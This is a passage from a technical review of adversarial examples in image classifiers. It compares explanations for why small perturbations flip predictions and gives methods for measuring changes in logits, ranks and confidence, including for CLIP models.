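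The evidence supports the claim about confidence better than the claim about accuracy. Every attack took a single gradient step, so the new output layers may have made the gradient less useful without moving the boundary. In the cat example, the constraint alone could raise the probability of "dog" to 73% at most, and the rest of the increase has to come from a change in the logits of the wrong classes.

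### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the nearby boundary to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

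$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is fragile if it fails the robust condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using fragile features. An attacker can then reverse these features with changes that people do not notice.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and his co-authors perturbed every training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class, so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled, with a picture of a cat marked "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

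| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence because every cat in that training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible objects from those labels would give clean cats that wrong label too, and would score close to zero. Only the faint pattern that had moved other training images towards "dog" could have taught the trained network to recognise real dogs.

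The perturbation therefore adds patterns that also occur in real photographs of the wrong class. On this account, the image gains real statistical evidence for the wrong class, while the visible evidence for the correct class stays almost intact. Overfitting does not easily explain the result either, since patterns peculiar to one training set would not help with new images.

The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that then did better on clean images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

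Preetum Nakkiran raised the main objection in 2019 by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. A new network trained on images with ordinary perturbations and random target labels reached 62.0% accuracy on clean images. When they designed the perturbations to fool one network while leaving the outputs of similar networks unchanged, accuracy was 11.3%, barely above guessing. Evidently, some perturbations flip a network's prediction without adding any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that other causes may exist, and replied that fragile features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

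Crawford and colleagues then used output probabilities to estimate how common these network-specific flips are. They trained four more copies of the attacked ResNet-50 from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far this average moved and divided that by the typical distance between the outputs for clean images of the two classes. A value of 1 means the average moved as far as it typically would if a cat image were replaced with a dog image, and a value near 0 means it hardly moved.

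| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the common perturbation limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack also changed the outputs of the other copies of the network, as the fragile-feature account predicts, but at 1/255 most did not. The boundary nearest to an image is therefore often specific to one trained network, and a boundary that other networks share lies somewhat further away.

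### What a small error rate under noise implies

Another explanation uses simple geometry and needs no theory of what networks learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford and colleagues argue that if random noise makes a classifier err even occasionally, the decision boundary lies close to the original image.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, at an $\ell_2$ distance $d$, so that the inputs on the far side fill a half-space. Add independent noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is then

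$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value.

Noise with σ = 0.1 is clearly visible on a CIFAR-10 image, since it equals about 26 steps of an 8-bit image. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the decision boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, which is 24 times that distance. If the boundary depends equally on every pixel value, an attacker can cross it by changing each value by 0.23/√3,072, or about one 8-bit step, even though the classifier is right on 99% of the noisy copies.

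Even a large reduction in the error rate under noise moves the boundary only a little farther from the image. Cutting the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. For the same boundary to lie beyond the reach of an 8/255 attack, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10⁶⁷. Consistent with this, when Sutton and colleagues added large random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training, the networks lost a good deal of accuracy without becoming much less vulnerable to attacks.

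The calculation applies to one image at a time, so an average error of 1% over a test set could come entirely from a few images. It also assumes that the boundary is flat. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 5.7 centred on the image, the error rate would still be 1%, but the clean image would be 24 times further from the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve noise, shows that at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error whatever the boundary's shape, but it doesn't limit how far the clean image itself can be from one.

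Some real boundaries may bend around the image in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues' random changes flipped small networks' classifications more often than they would with a flat boundary, so the formula could underestimate the distance to the boundary in those networks.

This account describes only where two classes tie. It doesn't explain whether the wrong class's score rises or the correct class's score falls, or how confident the network becomes beyond the boundary. It also doesn't explain why the network errs under noise, so it is compatible with each of the other accounts.

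### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) attributes the boundary's closeness to how training shapes it. Natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional surface in pixel space, called the image manifold, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. The training images all lie on that surface. According to the paper, the boundary therefore first moves close to the whole surface and then develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below cat images, for example, and just above guacamole images. Shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes if the network's scores change steeply in directions perpendicular to the surface. That steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small step off the surface.

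In simulations with two or three input dimensions, the boundary visibly behaved this way. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off.

For realistic inputs, the researchers approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They split each $\ell_2$ perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They then measured how much the part along the surface contributed to the change in the gap between the wrong and correct classes' logits, and how far an attack restricted to the surface had to move an image to flip its classification.

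| Images | Surface dimensions out of all inputs | Share of the effect expected by chance | Measured share | Distance needed along the surface, relative to a free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2% | 2% | 5.7 times |

The small measured shares do not show that the boundary runs parallel to the surface, although Shamir and colleagues read them as support for their model. Shares this small would be expected even if the networks' gradients were unrelated to the surface. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, the part of it along the surface would account, on average, for a share of its squared length equal to the surface's share of the dimensions. In a linear model, that part would account for the same share of the effect. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures match these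 expected shares, listed in the chance column, and the MNIST figure is higher.

The dimpled model suggests another interpretation of the wrong-label experiment. Suppose the clean images lie on the surface at height 0, and the first network's boundary is at −1 beneath the cats and at +1 above the guacamoles, with everything above the boundary classified as "cat". The attack moves cats down to −2 and labels them "guacamole", and moves guacamoles up to +2 and labels them "cat". If a second network trained on these images also leaves a gap of 1 between the images and its boundary, it puts the boundary at −1 where the cats were and at +1 where the guacamoles were. This is the same boundary as the first network's, so the second network classifies clean images correctly.

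Under this reading, too, the wrong class's score rises a lot, because the network classifies vast regions on either side of the surface as "cat" or "guacamole" even though images there resemble neither. The model doesn't explain why different networks share the same steep directions. Shamir and colleagues name the transfer of perturbations between networks as their main open problem. This gap matters because Crawford and colleagues found that a new network learns almost nothing from perturbations that fail to transfer, even though these also move images across the first network's boundary.

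### Interference between features in shared directions

The most recent account concerns how a network stores features internally. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers. A network can store more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction in the space of those numbers, but the directions cannot then all be at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $h$ is the list of stored numbers, then reading out feature $j$ gives

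$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The total interference from other features stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that all their interference favours the same wrong class. These small effects add up, as tiny pixel changes do in a linear model.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the true label is the class with the most evidence, so the true label can be recomputed after any perturbation. When a network had to pass 90 classes through 30 numbers, the perturbations found by PGD pointed almost exactly in the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In a network with as many numbers as classes, 1,000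 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the true label.

Superposition makes a more detailed prediction about the outputs than any of the other accounts. Let $w_c$ be the direction from which the last layer reads the logit of class $c$. If an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ moves the stored numbers along $w_t - w_s$, the logit of every class $c$ changes in proportion to

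$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

When the directions have equal length, the target class's score rises exactly as much as the original class's score falls. The attack also changes the scores of classes the attacker did not target. Suppose the directions for "car" and "truck" are at right angles, and "ship" overlaps with "car" by 0.6 and with "truck" by 0.2. An attack that raises "car" by 1 and lowers "truck" by 1 then also raises "ship" by 0.4.

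In one attack on a vision transformer, turning a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Across many attacks, Stevinson and colleagues compared the effects predicted from interference at the last layer with the actual effects on all classes except the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when a CIFAR-10 network had to represent its ten classes with two numbers, but only 0.16 when it could use ten. The narrower network was also much less accurate on clean images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. In networks without this bottleneck, stronger weight penalties cut the number of dimensions used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference at the last layer therefore describes attacks well only when the network is heavily compressed.

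The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that these tests on image classifiers cover only the class directions in the last layer, not the features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small models that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18, a real network, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many candidate features. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 of these features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This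 is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once. However, any unusual image might have a similar effect, and the fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary superposition in a real network to see how it affects robustness.

### Which observations separate the accounts

Most of these explanations are compatible. Linearity explains how small changes add up, the noise calculation relates error rates to distance from the boundary, and the other accounts concern which directions are sensitive and why. Shamir and colleagues call their model complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues, and suggest that fragile features correspond to directions off the image surface. Stevinson and colleagues propose that a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network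 and fragile in another if its direction interferes with the decision only in the second.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect fragile features to superposition, using a small model that reconstructs inputs made of 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. This matches the idea that robust training discards fragile features and so leaves less to store. However, the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly five or more times the size of an active weak feature, so an attack could erase any weak feature.

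Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the nearby boundary reflects something real in the data or an accident of one network. Two further results from Crawford and colleagues suggest that both occur and have different causes. They applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas images designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time, so their gain for the wrong class was far less stable.

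They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%, removing many of the accidental boundaries. It did not move the shared boundary, as the average change needed to alter the features that similar networks share stayed at 0.013, or about 3.3/255.

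## How to compare a classifier's outputs before and after a perturbation

Comparing every class's score for each image before and after the perturbation shows whether the wrong class's score rose or the correct class's score fell. A drop in accuracy doesn't show this. Neither does the fooling rate, the usual measure of an attack's success, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) also criticizes the fooling rate for counting a confusion between two dog breeds the same as a misread stop sign.

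### Recording the outputs in pairs

The procedure is simple enough to run on any classifier whose logits are available:

1. Choose images that the model classifies correctly, and switch off anything random inside the model, so that the same image always gives the same logits.
2. Store the full list of logits for each clean image, along with its correct label.
3. Attack each image under a stated norm and budget. Store the logits of the perturbed copy after every step of the attack, not only at the end.
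4. Make a control copy by moving each pixel value up or down at random by the same amount, and store its logits too. This shows how much of the change any perturbation of that size would cause.
5. Compare each perturbed copy with its own clean image, and keep the images that the attack failed to flip.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over a range of budgets.

Averaging over images, if done at all, is the last step. Storing the logits for every image is rarely a problem, since 1,000 logits for each of 50,000 ImageNet photos take up about 200 megabytes per perturbation budget.

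Storing logits is better than storing probabilities, partly because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the probability of the leading class in a two-class model rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17. An attack that cut the lead from 30 to 20 would not change the recorded probability.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) measured that level in a network trained on handwritten digits. The highest logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified clean digits. On digits that an attack had flipped, it averaged 10.8 for an early relative of PGD, 8.8 for the fast gradient sign method and 3.4 for DeepFool. The average over all ten logits also fell.

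A lower average logit isn't a general sign of attack, though. When Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of 16/255, the average logit usually rose (*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*). Subtracting each list's average from its logits before comparing the lists removes this shift.

### A flip that leaves the confidence unchanged

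Suppose a classifier with four classes gives a photo of a cat the logits (6, 4, 1, 0) for cat, dog, fox and owl. A perturbation swaps the cat and dog logits and leaves the other two unchanged, giving (4, 6, 1, 0).

| Measure | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | cat | dog |
| Confidence | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Entropy | 0.41 nats | 0.41 nats |
| Logit margin | 2 | 2 |
| True-class probability | 87.4% | 11.8% |
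| True-class margin | 2 | −2 |
| Rank of the true class | 1 | 2 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share, which for four classes gives 1.39 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). Swapping two classes' scores leaves entropy, confidence and the logit margin unchanged, because none of them depends on which class has which score. They measure how strongly the output favors one class, so a confident wrong answer can have the same values as a confident right one.

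Kalita and Singh measure the average absolute change in confidence over several altered copies of an image. They point out that this measure can stay near zero even when predictions flip, because the new label can have the same confidence as the old one. They therefore also report the share of copies that keep the original label, and combine the two into a score for detecting errors.

In the table, the true-class probability drops by 75.5 percentage points when the prediction flips. But you can't always tell from the true-class probability after the attack whether the prediction flipped. The true class must still be ahead if its probability is above 50%, and another class must have overtaken it if its probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the prediction may or may not have flipped if the true-class probability is between 0.1% and 50%.

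Two further measures compare the whole list of clean probabilities $p$ with the whole perturbed list $q$. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has moved between classes. In the example it is 0.76, because that much probability moved from "cat" to "dog". A flip requires a distance of at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the clean image, which is 0.38 here.

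The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio between the lists, weighted by the clean probabilities:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The probability of "cat" fell by a factor of $e^2$ and that of "dog" rose by the same factor, so the divergence is 0.874 × 2 − 0.118 × 2, or about 1.5 nats. Divergence has no upper limit. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the result unchanged in this symmetrical example, but it usually changes it, so a report should state which list comes first.

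Both measures can show a large change without showing which classes gained probability. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes may be almost certain of the correct class until a perturbation cuts that class to 40%. If the remaining 60% all goes to one wrong class, the prediction flips. If it spreads evenly over the other 999, each gets 0.06% and the prediction stays the same. In both cases, the total variation distance is about 0.6 and the divergence is about 0.92 nats. When the clean prediction is nearly certain, the divergence is close to $\ln(1/q_y)$, where $q_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$ after the perturbation, so the divergence gives little information beyond $q_y$ itself.

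The true-class margin distinguishes these two cases, since it is −0.4 for the flip and 6.5 for the even spread. Its sign always shows whether the correct class is still ahead. However, the margin doesn't identify which class overtook the correct one or measure changes among the lower-ranked classes. A useful minimum record for each pair therefore includes the true-class margin and the winning class, both before and after the perturbation, and the total variation distance as a measure of the overall change.

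### How far the classes move in the ranking

After a flip, the correct class may be a close second or far down the list. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, proposed two ranks to record this. One is the rank that the old label has after the attack, and the other is the rank that the new label had before it. Both are 2 in the cat example. The paper reports their averages over the flipped images, and for the network ResNet-152 with a budget of 4/255 and five steps, they differed greatly between versions of PGD:

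| What PGD tried to do | Images flipped | Average new rank of the old label | Average old rank of the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy loss | 99.5% | 247 | 21 |
| Push the old label's logit below the next highest | 99.6% | 22 | 5 |
| Reach the least probable class | 88.2% | 90 | 594 |

The attacks in the top two rows have almost the same fooling rate, but one pushed the original label more than ten times as far down the ranked list of labels because the two attacks optimise different losses.

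Mopuri and his co-authors measure the share of images whose original label falls below rank $K$ after the attack, for several values of $K$. At $K = 1$ this is the ordinary fooling rate. They attacked 10,000 correctly classified images on each of four ImageNet networks. DeepFool, which stops just past the nearest boundary it can find, nearly always swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third. When the share is plotted against $K$, the area under the curve was 0.02 for DeepFool on every network, compared with 0.68 to 0.83 for PGD.

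A fall in rank from 50th to 250th can mean little, because both classes may have negligible probabilities. Rank also doesn't measure how far a class is behind the top one, so a class ranked second may trail by 0.1 logits or by 10. When ranks are averaged over images, a few images with ranks in the hundreds can dominate the result.

For targeted attacks, the clean ranking also matters, because a class that already ranks near the top is an easy target. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts a success only if the target class was outside the top five on the clean image and in the top five after the perturbation. In one test, this rule excluded 11 of 600 images, and the attack succeeded on 99.5% of the rest.

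### Sweeping the budget

A single budget gives only a before and an after. Repeating the comparison at several budgets shows how the output got from one to the other. Suppose that each extra 1/255 of budget lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and raises the dog logit by 0.5, so that the flip in the cat example occurs on the way to 4/255:

| Budget | Cat | Dog | True-class margin | Total variation distance from the clean output |
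|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 11.8% | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 72.3% | 26.6% | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2/255 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3/255 | 26.6% | 72.3% | −1 | 0.61 |
| 4/255 | 11.8% | 87.4% | −2 | 0.76 |
| 6/255 | 1.8% | 97.9% | −4 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 99.6% | −6 | 0.88 |

This sweep has the typical shape. The true class's probability falls while a rival's (often the runner-up's) rises past it and levels off near 100%. Confidence falls to 49.4% where the two cross, then climbs again and passes its original value at 4/255, so a test at only 0 and 4/255 would show no change in confidence. Entropy does the reverse, peaking at 0.76 nats at the crossing.

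The crossing point is the budget at which the true-class margin reaches zero. It falls between two tested budgets, and testing more budgets between them can narrow the range. It is an upper limit on the image's input margin, because a better attack might bring the true-class margin to zero at a smaller budget.

When the probabilities level off, the margin can be used to identify the cause. Between 6/255 and 8/255, the probability of "dog" hardly changes, but the margin falls by another 2, so the attack is still working and the softmax has saturated. If the margin is flat as well, either the model is stable over that range or the attack has stalled, for example because the gradient has become too small to follow. You can find out which by trying a different attack or loss.

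A sudden jump may only mean that the tested budgets are too far apart. It may also mean that the attack found a different direction at the larger budget, often toward another class, which you can check in the recorded top class.

The worst-case true-class margin can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, because every perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. If the measured margin rises, the attack at the larger budget missed a perturbation it had already found at the smaller one. Starting each attack from the best perturbation found so far prevents this. Confidence, entropy and total variation distance can either rise or fall as the budget grows.

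There are three ways to make a sweep, and each measures something different. Rerunning the attack at every budget estimates the worst case for each budget. Scaling one fixed perturbation up and down shows how the outputs change along a straight line through pixel space, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they plotted the ten logits of a handwritten 4. Recording the logits at each step of a single attack shows when the flip happened and whether the margin was still falling at the last step, which would mean the attack needed more steps.

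A sweep over perturbation budgets can show that outputs are still changing a great deal after most images have flipped. Ganeshan and his co-authors tested PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a network with a training-based defence. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the share of images that flipped rose from 85.0% to 97.0%, while the average new rank of the old label went from 78 to 302. The number of steps also doubled from five to ten, so the larger budget may not explain all of the change. A sweep that changes one setting at a time avoids this ambiguity.

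### Why averages hide flips

A drop in average true-class probability doesn't show how many images flipped. If the average for 100 images drops from 90% to 81%, every image may have gone from 90% to 81% without any flipping, or ten may have flipped by going from 90% to zero while the others stayed the same. Average confidence, which uses the probability of whichever class is predicted, can be even less informative. If every image behaved like the cat example, average confidence would stay at 87.4% while accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

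Averaging across images also distorts the shape of a sweep. Suppose the true-class probability drops abruptly from near 100% to near zero at a budget of 1/255 for one image and 7/255 for another. Their average is about 50% between those budgets, which looks like a long plateau on the decision boundary, although neither image stays near 50%. The average over thousands of images that flip at different budgets is a smooth slope, even if each image's curve is steep.

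Averages over only the flipped images are also flawed because the group changes with the perturbation budget. A small budget flips only the easiest images, and a larger one adds harder images whose correct class may have started further ahead. The group's average margin can therefore change even if the margins of the images already in it stay the same.

A comparison is more informative if it shows the share of images flipped at each budget, along with the median, a low percentile and a high percentile of the true-class margin. A histogram of the crossing points gives nearly the same information in one picture.

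### Which wrong class wins

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, but some classes are much more likely than others. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* tested whether a model's correct answers predict its mistakes. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers averaged the logits over all the images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, then used the averages to rank the other nine classes. On both clean and attacked images, most errors went to classes near the top of this ranking. Ordinary networks often chose the second most probable class, while adversarially trained ones spread their errors slightly more widely. Because the ranking is an average for each class, it can predict the usual mistake on cat images but not the mistake on a specific image.

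In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) checked where each new label had ranked for the clean image. They started from 19,025 photos that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 cases in which a perturbation made for one network also fooled another. The new label came from the clean image's top three classes in 59.6% of these cases, and from its top five in 71.1%. Because the correct class takes one of those places, a label picked at random from the other 999 classes would fall in the top three 0.2% of the time and in the top five 0.4% of the time.

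Much of this reflects how similar the classes are. About 85% of the perturbed dog photos were classified as another kind of canine. Random choice would give only 13%, since ImageNet has 130 canine classes. For cats and their relatives, which have just 13 classes, the figure was 51%. These perturbations transferred between networks and had a large budget of 38/255, so the percentages may differ for an attack on a single network within the usual 8/255.

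Li, Xie and their colleagues describe this differently, writing that the adversarial label is "often completely irrelevant to the original one", but they report no count. The average old rank of 21 that Ganeshan and his co-authors found for PGD on ResNet-152 helps reconcile the two views. If most winners come from the top few classes, an average of 21 requires a minority from very far down.

In smaller tests, attacked images also flip mostly to similar classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that attacked images of cats are mostly classified as dogs, and that images of the two classes lie close together in the network's last hidden layer. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) changed only one pixel at a time. In one network, images of one class flipped easily to a second class and hardly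 ever to a third, and the pattern was much the same whether or not the attacker chose the target class.

A class that already scores high is easier to reach because it has a smaller gap to close and more weight in the cross-entropy gradient. An attacker who targets a specific class can still often reach a distant one, and similarity to the correct class helps only a little. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) tested five targeted attacks on three ImageNet networks, aiming at either the label closest in meaning to the correct one or the most distant. On average, the attacks reached the closest label 46% to 56% of the time and the most distant label 39% to 44% of the time, depending on the similarity measure.

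The perturbation itself can also determine which class an image flips to. The attack in *Almost for Free* (2026) applies one small image filter to every photo. When only faint changes were allowed, 40% of the successful flips on a ResNet went to "window screen", whatever the photo showed. When stronger changes were allowed, about six classes together accounted for 40% of the flips, and the five most common classes were all new. A single filter can't target each image's runner-up class, so it presumably adds a texture that the network associates with a few classes.

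The spread of errors across classes can also depend on the type of image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that, under adversarial training, errors from several classes were concentrated in a single dominant class on two hyperspectral datasets, whose images record many more wavelengths than a colour photo. On ordinary photos, the errors were spread more evenly.

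A table of true classes against winning classes shows such patterns. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) calls it an adversarial confusion matrix and uses it to find the class with the highest error under attack. This matrix records only the class each attack ended in. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) instead tabulates every class that a search could reach from each input within the budget. In a toy problem with four classes and no errors on the original points, 74% of the points in one class could reach a second class and 14% could reach a third, but none could reach the fourth. One point can count towards several classes, so this table can include classes that an attacker could reach but a single attack did not.

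### Models that match images to text

Large image-text models need no fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains, the user supplies a text label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns the image and each label into lists of numbers. The logit of class $k$ is the cosine similarity between the image's list $v$ and the label's list $t_k$, divided by a temperature τ:

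$$z_k = \frac{\cos(v, t_k)}{\tau}$$

A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities. CLIP learned the softmax temperature during training, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives its value as 0.01. Dividing by this temperature multiplies every similarity by 100.

Because of that factor, small shifts in similarity can change the probabilities a lot. According to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for matching image-text pairs and around 0.1 for pairs that don't match. Suppose the correct label has a similarity of 0.30 and the runner-up 0.27. The logit margin is 3, so the correct label is about 20 times as probable, but an attack can erase that lead by lowering the correct label's similarity by 0.015 and raising the runner-up's by the same amount.

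Confidence is a poor basis for comparing such models, because each learns its own multiplier for the similarities. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the learned multipliers of models with different image and text encoders ranged from 57 to 92. With two labels, a similarity lead of 0.05 gives 94.5% confidence at a multiplier of 57 and 99.0% at 92. Adding a label also lowers the probability of all the others and may change which label ranks first. A comparison before and after an attack must therefore use the same labels, and should record the similarities themselves.

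Similarities also have a fixed scale from −1 to 1, unlike ordinary logits, so one can check whether the correct label lost similarity or the wrong one gained it. *CLIPure* (2025) compared a photo of a valley with an attacked version that was misclassified as a "stupa", a kind of Buddhist monument, by measuring the similarity of each to the ImageNet labels and 10,000 other words. The clean image's similarities looked normal across the ranking, but the attacked image was abnormally similar to the wrong labels at the top, so the wrong class clearly gained evidence in this case. This is only one image, although flips themselves are easy to produce. AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 cut undefended CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero.

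In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort usually needed fewer than 100 gradient steps to fool the model, and found that the altered images matched the attacker's exact words and also related descriptions of the wrong class. If the label list contains several such descriptions, they split the probability between them, so the confidence in any one of them understates the shift toward the wrong class. Adding the probabilities of labels with the same meaning corrects for this. Neither Fort nor *CLIPure* counted how often the winning label had already ranked high on the clean image, as Ozbulak and colleagues did for ordinary classifiers.

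## How the attack's objective sets the confidence of the wrong answer

The confidence of a wrong answer depends partly on the attacker's choice of objective, the quantity the attack minimises or maximises, because the objective determines where the attack stops. In the budget sweep on the cat photo, "dog" drew level with "cat" at 49.4%, which is roughly the confidence an attack would produce if it stopped at the flip. An attack that used the whole budget of 8/255 would produce the 99.6% that "dog" reached at the end of the sweep.

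### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced such an attack to measure how robust a classifier is. The attack takes repeated linear steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Because the steps can end exactly on the decision boundary, it enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

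In a linear model with a clean margin of 4, the extra 2% puts the wrong class ahead by 0.08. That lead gives the wrong class a confidence of 52% if there are two classes, and at most that if there are more. In a real network, the last step can land somewhat further past the boundary, but the search then stops.

The perturbations are correspondingly small. For GoogLeNet, their average length was 0.19% of the image's length, with both treated as vectors. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, at the smallest perturbation limit that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

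Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, objected that nothing in DeepFool pulls the search back towards the original image, so it often goes further than necessary. Their attack, FAB, finds the point on the estimated boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

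FAB finishes by searching the line between the original and the best adversarial image for the point where the correct and wrong classes have equal logits. Suppose the wrong class's logit is 1 higher than the correct class's at the adversarial image and 4 lower at the original. If the logits changed linearly, they would be equal a fifth of the way from the adversarial image to the original. FAB checks the network's output at that point and repeats the estimate, three times in all. It keeps the misclassified image closest to the original, where the two logits are almost equal, so the confidence in the wrong class is about 50% or lower.

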